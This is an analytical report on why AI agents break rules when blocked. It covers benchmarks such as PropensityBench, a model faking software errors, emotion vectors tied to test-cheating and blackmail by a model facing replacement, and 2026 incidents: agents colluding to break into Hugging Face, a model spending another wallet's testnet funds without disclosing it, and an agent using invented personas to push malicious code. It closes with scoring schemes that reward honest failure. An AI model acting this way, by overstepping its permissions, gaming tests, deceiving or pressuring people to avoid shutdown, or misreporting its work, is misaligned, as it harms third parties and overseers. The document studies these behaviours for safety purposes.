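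*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a choice between two tools for the same task. One was safe, and the agent's instructions banned the other and described the harm it would do. In one scenario, the banned tool obtained a system's log files by forcing a higher level of access. The safe tool always returned an error, with a message that the fault was in the system behind the tool and not in the agent's request, while the banned tool worked immediately. All the tools were simulated, and the 979 scenarios covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI systems that copy or extend themselves.

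After the opening task, the agent received up to twelve messages that put it under increasing pressure. Each run used one of six kinds:

- a deadline, which moved from more than six months away to less than an hour
- financial losses
- a shortage of computing resources or reliable data
- threats to restrict or replace the agent
- offers of more influence and authority
- assurances that fewer people were watching and that the agent was unlikely to be caught

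Later messages also came from more senior people, ending with executives or board members. The agent had up to twelve turns after each message, and the run ended if it used the banned tool.

Without pressure, o3 used the banned tool in about 2.2% of scenarios, while Qwen 3 8B, a small model, used it in 57.8%. With pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro used it in 79.0%, the highest rate among the models. Sehwag and colleagues found that pressure raised the rate for all four models they examined most closely, including o3. They also report that a model's general ability had little to do with its rate, unlike in the programming tests.

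Part of the increase could come from agents having more opportunities to use the banned tool. A run without pressure lasts up to 12 turns, while a full run with pressure lasts up to 156. If an agent had a 5% chance of using the tool in each block of 12 turns, whatever the messages said, its chance of using it at least once in 13 blocks would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. This calculation treats the blocks as independent, which they are not, because the agent can read its own earlier refusals. Even so, a fair test would repeat the task for the same number of turns with neutral messages. Sehwag and colleagues did find that many agents switched to the banned tool as soon as the pressure began, which suggests that the messages had some effect of their own.

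If an agent stopped working on the task, the run continued with a message that applied more pressure. An agent that refused twelve times and gave in after the last message counted the same in the main score as one that gave in immediately, although the researchers also measured how late each agent gave in. The results show how long an agent holds out when it cannot end the run by admitting failure. They are weaker evidence of what it would do if it could report the broken tool and stop.

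Giving the banned tools harmless-sounding names raised o4-mini's rate of using them under pressure from 15.8% to 59.3% across the benchmark. The log-file tool's new name, for example, no longer mentioned forcing access, but its description and the warnings about its consequences stayed the same. Both versions offered the same result for the same harm, so a difference in payoffs can't explain the increase. It looks more like the sensitivity to wording that other studies found in bets. When asked, the models called the banned tools unsafe more than 99% of the time, so they were not ignorant of the rules.

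The banned tool always worked, so choosing it was not variance-seeking. The only uncertainty was whether the agent would be caught. One of the six kinds of pressure, messages about weaker oversight, made breaking the rule less of a gamble by lowering the chance of being caught from above 90% to 0.01%. The agent had twelve turns whether the stated deadline was an hour or six months away, so any effect of the deadline messages came from reading them, not from a real shortage of time. Kocher and colleagues' students, in contrast, really had only 4 seconds to choose.

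### Rules that stand in the way

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) studies pressure that comes mainly from rules that block a task. In one example, an agent had to get a user to Tokyo by 9 a.m., but a rule forbade air travel and the fastest train would arrive five hours late. The agent checked every rail route, argued that the urgency justified an exception, and booked a flight. When the request did not stress urgency, the agent apologised and explained that no permitted route would arrive in time.

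Jiang and Tang tested five models on travel planning, web tasks, tool use and a medical scenario. They measured the average share of rules an agent followed at each step and the share of tasks in which it succeeded. An agent could succeed by breaking a rule or by correctly explaining that a task was impossible.

| Model | Rules kept, low pressure | Rules kept, high pressure | Success, low pressure | Success, high pressure |
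|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |

Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents deliberately trade safety for success. GPT-4o's results fit that conclusion, since it followed fewer rules under pressure and succeeded more often. Llama-3-70B changed in the same direction, but only slightly. The other three models followed fewer rules and also succeeded less often. They may have made bad bets, but they could just as easily have been confused, since high-pressure tasks may be harder. In an earlier trial, the researchers found that longer tasks and unreliable tools made agents break more rules even without urgent messages.

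Jiang and Tang tested whether the pressure itself mattered by separating the part of the agent that plans from the urgent messages and tool failures. With this separation, Gemini's rule-keeping fell by 12.5 percentage points instead of 22.4, and GPT-4o's fell by 14.6 instead of 16.6. Therefore, either most of GPT-4o's fall has another cause or the separation was incomplete.

They also argue that better reasoning makes the problem worse, because stronger models come up with better excuses. They had GPT-4o rate how strongly each agent's written reasoning justified breaking a rule, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o averaged 4.6 and Qwen3-8B averaged 1.6. But stronger models write more elaborate reasoning of every kind, and one of the models GPT-4o rated was itself. Asking GPT-4o to check its plan for violations before acting did not help. Its rule-keeping fell by 18.0 points with the check and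 16.6 without it.

Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, offer a formula for this behaviour. They define pressure as the work still needed divided by the agent's remaining capacity, such as its remaining steps, with urgent messages multiplying the result. The agent then tries to minimise

pressure × chance of failing + penalty for breaking a rule

The conclusion that the agent will break the rule if pressure exceeds the penalty holds only if compliance is certain to fail and the violation is certain to work. With a pressure of 8 and a penalty of 5, the agent loses 8 by refusing and 5 by committing a violation that always works, so it breaks the rule. If the violation works only half the time, the expected loss from breaking the rule is 4 + 5 = 9, and the agent refuses. So this agent, like one with a threshold payoff, is less willing to break a rule when the result is uncertain.

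Jiang and colleagues also claim that pressure grows without limit as an agent uses up its steps, even if nothing goes wrong, but their formula does not imply this. An agent with 10 steps of work left and 20 steps available has a ratio of 0.5. After five useful steps, it has 5 steps of work left and 15 available, so the ratio falls to 0.33. Pressure rises only if the agent falls far enough behind, which is also when the deadline models predict gambling. Jiang and colleagues describe their formulas as conceptual and not for calculation. Their experimental figures repeat those of Jiang and Tang, so they add no independent evidence.

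### Agents that invent an obstacle

An agent that cannot finish a task can also lie about why. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) began with a test of a banking assistant running on GPT-4o. A user threatened to shut it down unless it released some information. The assistant replied three times with what looked like a software error, with memory addresses, and returned to normal when the user offered a valid security code. The paper reports that no such error had occurred. The addresses also contained the letter w, which does not appear in hexadecimal, the notation used for memory addresses.

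The researchers then built a controlled version in which GPT-4o had to help a customer with a request that its workflow would not let it complete. A second model played the increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers added instructions in stages to rule out truthful replies. At various stages, the assistant could no longer step out of its role, say that company policy prevented it from helping, or take back a false statement.

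When GPT-4o could still give truthful replies, it invented no system faults in 360 turns, but it revealed information from its instructions 62 times and stepped out of its role 26 times. After the researchers removed the customer's data from its instructions and made it stay in its role, it invented faults in 8 of 60 turns. When it had no truthful reply available, it did so in 29 of 60. In one case, it described a slow transfer from the customer records system to a billing module, although its instructions mentioned no billing module or transfer. It invented faults in six of eight longer sessions of 60 turns each, and the number of turns affected ranged from 1 to 30.

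The behaviour that Rodríguez and colleagues call spontaneous was only partly so. Earlier stages had given GPT-4o permission to offer plausible explanations and hinted at this kind of answer, and the strictest stage included examples. The researchers write that, by that stage, only an invented fault satisfied every instruction, so an assistant that gives one may be following its instructions as well as it can. The results from when truthful replies were still allowed are more informative, because GPT-4o did not invent faults even though its instructions hinted that it could.

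The lie could be a bet that the customer would give up instead of checking, but the experiment offered no safer option whose value we could compare with the lie's. The assistant returned to truthful replies only if the researchers gave it correct data before it had invented faults over several turns. This resembles escalation of commitment, but the evidence comes from single trials, and the model may only have been staying consistent with the conversation so far. The study tested only GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

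### A direction for desperation

People who behave this way often say they were desperate. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) tested whether something comparable happens inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then fed the stories back in and recorded the model's internal activity. This gave the researchers a characteristic pattern, or vector, for each emotion. Each vector is a direction in the model's internal states, like the one that changed the size of bets in Lee and colleagues' slot-machine study, but it was derived from stories about emotions rather than from bets.

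The researchers checked that each vector was most active in passages about its emotion. They also gave the model messages that differed only in a number. As a user reported taking increasingly dangerous doses of a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The vectors therefore respond to the meaning of a situation, not just to emotional words.

In one programming task, the model had to add up a list of numbers faster than any general method could. Its first program was correct but too slow. The model noticed that the test lists shared a mathematical property, which allowed a quick shortcut that would not work for other lists. The "desperate" vector was weak at the start, became stronger after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating with this shortcut, and fell when the shortcut passed the tests. The vector also became stronger during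 a long programming session when the model noticed that it was using up its text limit.

A vector could rise before a cheat without causing it, so Anthropic also steered the model by strengthening or weakening vectors while it worked. On a set of similar impossible tasks, strengthening "calm" made cheating less common, while weakening "calm" or strengthening "desperate" made it more common by about the same amount. The model's text included outbursts in capital letters when "calm" was weakened. When "desperate" was strengthened, however, the written reasoning sometimes remained orderly and showed no sign of emotion, so a person who read only the text could miss the change.

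The shortcut in the programming task was almost certain to work, because the model could see that it fitted every test. Anthropic's second case involved more risk. The model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had discovered that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Strengthening "desperate" raised that rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it.

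Blackmail can fail, since the executive might refuse or report it, and an assistant about to be shut down has little left to lose. Blackmail in this situation comes closer to gambling for resurrection than anything in the programming tests. But there is no comparison with the same assistant when its position is safe, and no measure of whether blackmail works out worse on average than an honest appeal. Anthropic says the released version of the model rarely blackmails anyone.

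Anthropic does not claim that the model feels desperate. The same vector became active when the model read a desperate email from another character, so it represents the concept wherever it appears in the text. Steering shows that strengthening the vector can cause cheating, but not how much of the model's ordinary cheating it explains. Weakening the "nervous" vector made blackmail more common. Strengthening the "angry" vector also did so up to a point, beyond which the model exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage.

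According to Anthropic, the vectors come largely from the model's initial training on human writing, and later training changes when they become active. This supports the imitation explanation, since a model trained on many stories about desperate people would learn that they cut corners. The payoff explanation is still possible, because a model that had learned from pass-fail rewards to cheat when it was failing would need some internal signal of failure, and the "desperate" vector might be part of that signal. Measuring how the vector affects cheating before and after pass-fail training would help to separate the two explanations.

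### Artificial scenarios and older models

Most of these tests show the agent a forbidden solution and remove the permitted ones. In ordinary work, the agent might have to find the forbidden solution itself, and it could often ask someone for help. Jiang and Tang argue that their results understate the danger because real stakes would add to the pressure. But real stakes would also make the harm from breaking a rule real, which could make an agent more careful.

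A model may also suspect that it is in a test, and might then behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it concludes that nobody can be hurt. This suspicion affects comparisons between two versions of a test less than the rates themselves, because it should change behavior similarly in both versions. One such comparison is between tools with harmful and harmless names, although an alarming name could itself make a scenario look like a test.

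All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones. Rates can change a lot between versions, as they did between the early and released versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Comparisons within a study are more likely to remain useful, particularly those between agents with and without a way to stop.

### Separating a gamble from a broken rule

In the programming tests and PropensityBench, the permitted method never works, while the forbidden one always works or works whenever the agent can find a trick. An agent that gambles only when it is failing would break the rule here, but so would one that ignores rules whenever they are inconvenient. To tell these agents apart, researchers would have to vary the chance that the permitted method succeeds.

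Suppose the permitted method succeeds with probability s, and the forbidden one succeeds with probability 0.4 and otherwise damages the user's files. An agent that cares only about passing should use the permitted method when s is above 0.4 and the forbidden one when s is below 0.4. For an agent that also counts the damage as half as bad as a pass is good, the forbidden method is worth 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1, so it should switch only when s is below 0.1. An agent that uses the forbidden method even when s is 0.9 is either disregarding the rule or misjudging the odds, rather than responding to failure.

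The test would also need to give the agent a stated score for honestly reporting failure. If that score is 0.2, an agent that cares only about its score should still gamble when s is below 0.4, because the forbidden method earns 0.4 on average, more than either alternative. If the score is 0.5, the agent should never gamble, and should stop whenever s is below 0.5. An agent that still uses the forbidden method in that case is doing so for some reason other than the payoff, such as imitation or a learned habit.

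## Incidents involving AI agents

In three incidents in the summer of 2026, blocked AI agents found forbidden solutions in other people's systems and accounts. No researcher had planned these solutions.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of tasks that measures how well an AI agent can attack software. Each task identifies a weakness in a program that the agent must use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. On 7 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, intending to isolate them from each other and from the internet. Under the instructions, agents could use only the identified weakness and would fail if they used any other approach. But an estimated 30–40% of the tasks cannot be solved using that weakness, which ExploitGym's developers did not intend.

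OpenAI later let two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, study about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents, usually those given impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave each other messages in a shared system meant for installing software. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through this system.

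Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without attacking the program. They wrongly believed that a grader would read the record of each attempt and fail any agent that got its flag this way. OpenAI used no such grader, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the supposed grader. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents gained administrator-level control of part of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories.

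Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues found that wanting information about the grader was usually a stronger motive. They had an AI model sort the reasons in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
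|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of these agents were mainly trying to understand the grader, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or records. The researchers had no time to check this classification closely, and the two motives overlap because records of earlier attempts might also have shown how the grader worked.

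The incident meets the first two conditions of the four-part test. Most of the agents on the message board could not pass honestly, and Hugging Face bore the damage from the break-in. The third condition probably holds too. The attack did Hugging Face a lot of damage and was unlikely to help the agents, many of whom had no clear idea how it would.

The best evidence on the fourth condition, that risk grows as failure nears, comes from experiments that the agents ran on their own attempts. Some experiments were likely to end the attempt of the agent that tried them, so the organising agents looked for volunteers that had little computing budget left, or that had already seen their flag and so believed the grader would fail them. In one message, an agent urged a reluctant volunteer to go ahead because the volunteer had no score left to lose. By contrast, an agent that expected its flag to pass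 gave up a riskier trick, which it estimated would help in less than 5% of cases and might spoil its attempt in more than 20%.

Agents with less to lose seem to have accepted more risk. But the volunteers were mostly trying to help other agents pass, not to rescue their own attempts, so this was not gambling for resurrection in the usual sense. The examples were also selected largely by an AI model, and nobody has compared how often agents with good and poor prospects volunteered.

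The agents often recognised that they were acting outside the task. One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did. One of them noted that there was no user to notify. An agent could end its attempt by submitting an answer, but without a flag it would fail and earn nothing.

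### The wallet

On 26 June, a different problem stopped an OpenAI research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family during training. The model had to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency and publish some small programs on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network. Publishing them requires a fee in test tokens, which have no market value. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* reports that OpenAI gave the model no funded wallet and no permission to spend from any account it found.

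The model first tried the services that hand out test tokens but got none, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*. It then searched for accounts whose recovery phrases were public, checked 362 addresses, and paid the fee from one with a large enough balance. It reported that the task was complete but did not mention where the money came from. OpenAI discovered the incident on 25 September, three months later, according to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026).

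This looks less like a gamble than the Hugging Face attack does. It is closer to looting, because the gain was small, nearly certain and at someone else's expense. The first condition holds because the model could not finish the task without tokens. The second also holds if the model's reward depended only on finishing. The third fails because the account had enough tokens and the payment was almost certain to work. The remaining risk was that somebody would object, and leaving the payment out of the report made that less likely.

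The model could easily have stopped, delivered the updated prototype, and explained in its final report that it had no tokens to publish the programs.

Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes the model's reasoning about whether using the funds was ethical. The model concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and that Sepolia tokens were worthless. This judgement overlooked that the model had just failed to obtain any tokens and that the next developer might have the same trouble.

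Engadget writes that the agent hid what it had done, but OpenAI says only that the model did not disclose it. The quoted reasoning includes a doubt about ethics but no plan to avoid discovery. The model may have left out the source of the fee because it had already decided the matter was trivial, but either way the person reading the report was not told.

### The UK institute's test runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, runs some tests on simulated computer networks. An agent has to break in and find, for example, a protected piece of data. In July, AISI tested seven models on two of these networks, with internet access and with the developers' filters against hacking switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) identifies 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs.

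| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

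Some of these agents had reason to think they were failing, because a mistake in the prompt led them to believe that no solution existed within the limits of the task. In other runs, agents went outside those limits even though they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended, so it is uncertain whether they met the first condition. They may still have been struggling, since AISI describes the task as hard.

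The attempt to deceive the maintainer fits the third condition better than anything in the wallet incident. One careful person can stop such a trick, but if it succeeds, everyone who uses the software bears the harm. AISI does not mention the agent losing anything by trying, so the second condition probably holds too. The agents also had no specific instruction against social engineering (manipulating people to get access).

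AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed that the scenario was fictional. This matters for the third condition because an agent that thought the maintainer was part of the exercise would have seen no harm in the trick. It would have been mistaken about its situation rather than making a reckless bet.

Mythos 5 agents acted this way in 9 of 43 runs, but this does not show that a new agent has a 21% chance of doing so. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and followed them. Similarly, OpenAI reports that in the GPT-5.6 Sol run, the model reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public. Several of the ten runs may therefore have resulted from one agent's behaviour.

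### Other explanations

AISI's main explanation is that the agents pursued the goal persistently. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", a fitting name for an agent that fulfills a request without regard to what the person wanted. Persistence can look like gambling for resurrection. An agent might try one method after another, starting with the permitted ones, and stop when something works. It would finish an easy task without breaking any rules, but on a hard one it would run out of permitted methods and move on to forbidden ones. Its rule-breaking would increase as it came closer to failing, even though it never weighed the risk.

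Persistence doesn't explain why some agents at Hugging Face ruined their own attempts in order to help other agents. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had practised working together in some of their training, and the agents may have treated requests on the message board as instructions. If so, part of the attack came from agents following other agents' requests, regardless of their own chances of passing.

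OpenAI's report gives some support to the payoff explanation. In May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible training task, which required files from the internet that the agent had no permission to reach. The agent spent a long time on the task and tried, unsuccessfully, to get internet access by attacking the shared software system. By the end of the month, other agents had succeeded. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports OpenAI's finding that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. An agent could learn from such rewards to look for a way around a block without learning to estimate the odds. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so the contribution of these rewards is unknown.

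In all three incidents, the task was also badly set up or lacked something the agent needed. That explains why the agents got stuck, but other agents could have stopped when they met the same faults. AISI accepts that its own configuration contributed, but says this does not fully explain what happened, because agents with correct instructions did similar things.

The wallet incident fits best with the idea that the model judged the harm to be trivial. OpenAI concluded that a model can substitute its own judgement about harm for the account holder's permission. Agents in the Hugging Face incident did something similar. When one proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another, which had found the first way into Hugging Face's servers, vetoed the idea as social engineering. Another agent kept using stolen credentials but would not delete or restart the company's machines.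 These agents limited some kinds of harm but ignored whether they had permission.

The organisations that published these accounts also have interests in them. A developer benefits if readers see an attack as a side effect of a test, and an account of a very capable model can serve as advertising. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, who say they note any omission that is important to their conclusions. They also write that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their judgements about wording and redactions. The investigators could not run the research model responsible for most of the attack. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, to read the records, and found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

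But OpenAI also published facts that reflect badly on it. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. After an alert on 27 June, OpenAI staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. AISI, which does not sell models, was investigating its own mistake, and it plans an outside review by METR.

### Agents that stopped quietly

Incident reports cannot show how many blocked agents stopped and said so. Inquiries into rogue traders have the same gap.

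The records from the Hugging Face incident leave out these agents because OpenAI chose most of the records by searching for agents that had used the message board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and 30–40% had impossible tasks, 6,000 to 8,000 agents were blocked. Only about 1,200 agents, blocked or not, reached the board. The other blocked agents may have reported failure, run out of budget or cheated alone, so they can't all be counted as honest. The shared system also held nearly 19 million entries outside the message board, and most of those seemed related to cheating on hacking tasks.

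OpenAI's account of the wallet incident covers a single run. If 1,000 other runs hit the same obstacle and 990 ended with the model reporting that it had no tokens, the incident would be a rare lapse, but if only 10 did, it would be the model's usual response.

AISI counted all its runs, but did not state in its summary how many had the faulty prompt. Suppose 5 of the 10 runs with unauthorised actions had it. If 20 runs in total had the faulty prompt, then 25% of the agents that believed they were blocked took unauthorised actions, compared with about 5% of the others. If 60 runs had it, the rate was about 8% in both groups, and believing the task was impossible made no difference.

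## Rewarding honest failure

The blocked agents at Hugging Face would have received no reward for stopping, so they had no reason to stop while another approach might still work. Developers can change this by giving agents a separate score for honestly reporting failure.

### Scoring an answer, an error and an abstention

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error earns 0, and abstaining (saying "I don't know" or reporting that the task is not done) earns *a*. An agent with probability *p* of being right earns *p* on average if it answers, so it should answer only if *p* is above *a*. Pass-fail grading sets *a* to 0, so the agent should answer whenever it has any chance of being right.

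The grader can instead leave abstaining at 0 and subtract λ points for each error. An agent with probability p of being right then averages p − λ(1 − p) by answering, which is positive if p is above λ/(1 + λ). To make the agent answer only when its confidence is above t, the grader sets the penalty at t/(1 − t), which is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. With a penalty of 3, an agent that is exactly 75% sure averages 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as abstaining.

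Rewarding abstention and penalizing errors create the same incentives unless the agent's total score has a floor. If a correct answer scores 1, abstaining 0.75 and an error 0, subtracting 0.75 from each score and multiplying by 4 gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −3 for an error. An agent already at the floor loses nothing from another error, but it can still gain points by abstaining.

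### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. It argues that some errors are a statistical result of learning to predict text, and that they survive later training because developers optimise models for tests that reward guessing. The paper examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine used pass-fail grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

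OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post with the same title, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Score per 100 questions, errors cost 0 | 22 | 24 |
| Score per 100 questions, errors cost 1 | −4 | −51 |

The older o4-mini scores higher on accuracy, although it makes almost three times as many errors. If each error carried a penalty of 1, a model that never answered would outscore both.

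Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the confidence threshold and the penalty in each question. (They give the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3.) Stating the penalty has little effect on models that developers have trained to answer everything. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for each error on questions in mathematics, medicine and science. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is 99% sure, and one that answers everything with 10% errors averages −9.1 points per question.

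### Training with three scores

Mohamadi and colleagues then put the penalty into the training reward. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics problems with different penalties. The table gives results per 100 problems, and the last two columns give each model's score under a mild and a severe penalty.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Score, errors cost 1 | Score, errors cost 10 |
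|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 60 | 35 |

The model trained with a penalty of 1 gave up one correct answer and avoided five errors. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 avoided another 3.5 errors but lost almost 25 correct answers, which is worthwhile only if errors are very harmful. No single model was best for both penalties.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models on factual questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. With a model that could consult retrieved documents, errors on one benchmark fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. A pass-fail reward gave the same model slightly more correct answers, 60.3%, but twice as many errors, and abstention soon fell almost to zero. This is good evidence for Kalai and colleagues'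 claim that pass-fail rewards teach guessing. On the hardest benchmark, the three-level reward cut errors from 76.7% to 5.3% for a model without documents, but correct answers also fell, from 7.9% to 3.6%.

The size of the reward for saying "I don't know" matters a great deal when a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions, scoring a correct answer 1, an error −1 and "I don't know" *a*, a value they varied. A model should answer if its confidence is above (1 + *a*)/2.

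| Score for abstaining | Confidence needed | Granite abstained | Qwen abstained | Qwen correct | Qwen wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% | 55.7% | 27.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% | 48.0% | 10.3% |

Before training, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly. If it could not tell which of its answers were right, its confidence would be 46.8% on every question, and it should switch from always answering to never answering once the threshold passes that figure. Its results are close to that pattern. Qwen started at 67.5% and changed more gradually, so it seems to have had some sense of which of its answers were right. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

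On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite did not learn to abstain when abstaining scored −0.25. It had abstained on only 0.03% of problems before training, and reinforcement learning cannot strengthen a behavior that a model almost never produces.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used an even more generous reward, giving 1 for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty and 0 for an error. A model could maximise this reward by abstaining on everything, but the trained model abstained on only 55.2% of the questions in one factual test, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. According to the paper, training finds the smallest change that earns the reward, which is to keep the confident answers and replace the doubtful ones with admissions of uncertainty.

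### Learning to refuse everything

A model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on every puzzle. A similar model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles early in training. It later abstained on only about 10% of them, but still on nearly all the hard ones. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap", in which a model stops answering before it has had a chance to learn the correct answers. Once the model abstains on every attempt at a question, all the attempts earn the same reward, so it has nothing to learn from.

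Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* why a model that almost always abstains can be slow to start answering again. In the policy gradient, the change in the tendency to answer includes the factor p(1 − p), where p is now the probability of answering. As p approaches 0, the reward for good answers has less effect. Developers usually also pull the model back towards its original behaviour, but in the standard form this pull contains the same factor, so it fades too.

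Che and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of questions where answering every one lost points on average. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering 500 easier questions dropped from 1 to below 0.01. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. Removing the reward signal from errors on hard questions kept the model answering, so those errors caused the drop. A larger model also stopped answering and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

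Their remedy is to make the model answer every question in training and state its confidence c, then apply the threshold only when people use it. If the true chance of being right is q, the model loses on average

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

so its best report is c = q. The second term creates a bad incentive, though. A model that is right 40% of the time loses 0.24 a question, but it could lose nothing by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting a confidence of 0. Che and colleagues therefore add a reward for correct answers that is large enough to outweigh this.

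With this method, the smaller model was confident enough to answer about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The experiments cover one family of models and short factual questions, and the researchers read the model's confidence from its internal state instead of asking for it. Wei and colleagues avoided collapse, and Che and colleagues think this is because Wei's team used a penalty of only 1 and probably had easier training questions on average.

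### Agents that should stop

An agent often has to act before it discovers that a task is impossible. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair had one task the agent could complete and an almost identical one on which it should stop, for example because a detail was missing, a tool was broken or records conflicted. An agent had to get both right to score, so always acting or always refusing scored 0%, and deciding at random whether to act could score no more than 25%.

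The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%. Some agents honestly reported that they could not go on, but only after taking an irreversible step, when the report was too late to be much use. One cancelled a traveller's flight before finding that it couldn't book a replacement. The ability to stop at the right time was largely unrelated to the ability to complete tasks, so agents that complete more tasks will not necessarily be better at stopping.

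Some recent training still gives agents little reason to stop. *Bench2Robust* (2026) trains agents to recover from tool failures with a reward of up to 1 for finishing a task and up to 0.3 for completing some of the required steps. The agents have separate rules to stop after exhausting the alternatives, but correctly stopping on an impossible task earns no extra reward. An accepted way to stop can reduce cheating even without a reward. GPT-5 cheated far less on impossible software repairs after Zhong and colleagues gave it that option.

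### When a payment does not prevent cheating

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of finishing a task honestly and a 60% chance if it cheats. If success earns a reward of 1 and giving up earns 0.3, the agent prefers giving up to an honest attempt. But cheating has an expected reward of 0.6, so the reward for giving up isn't enough by itself to stop the agent from cheating.

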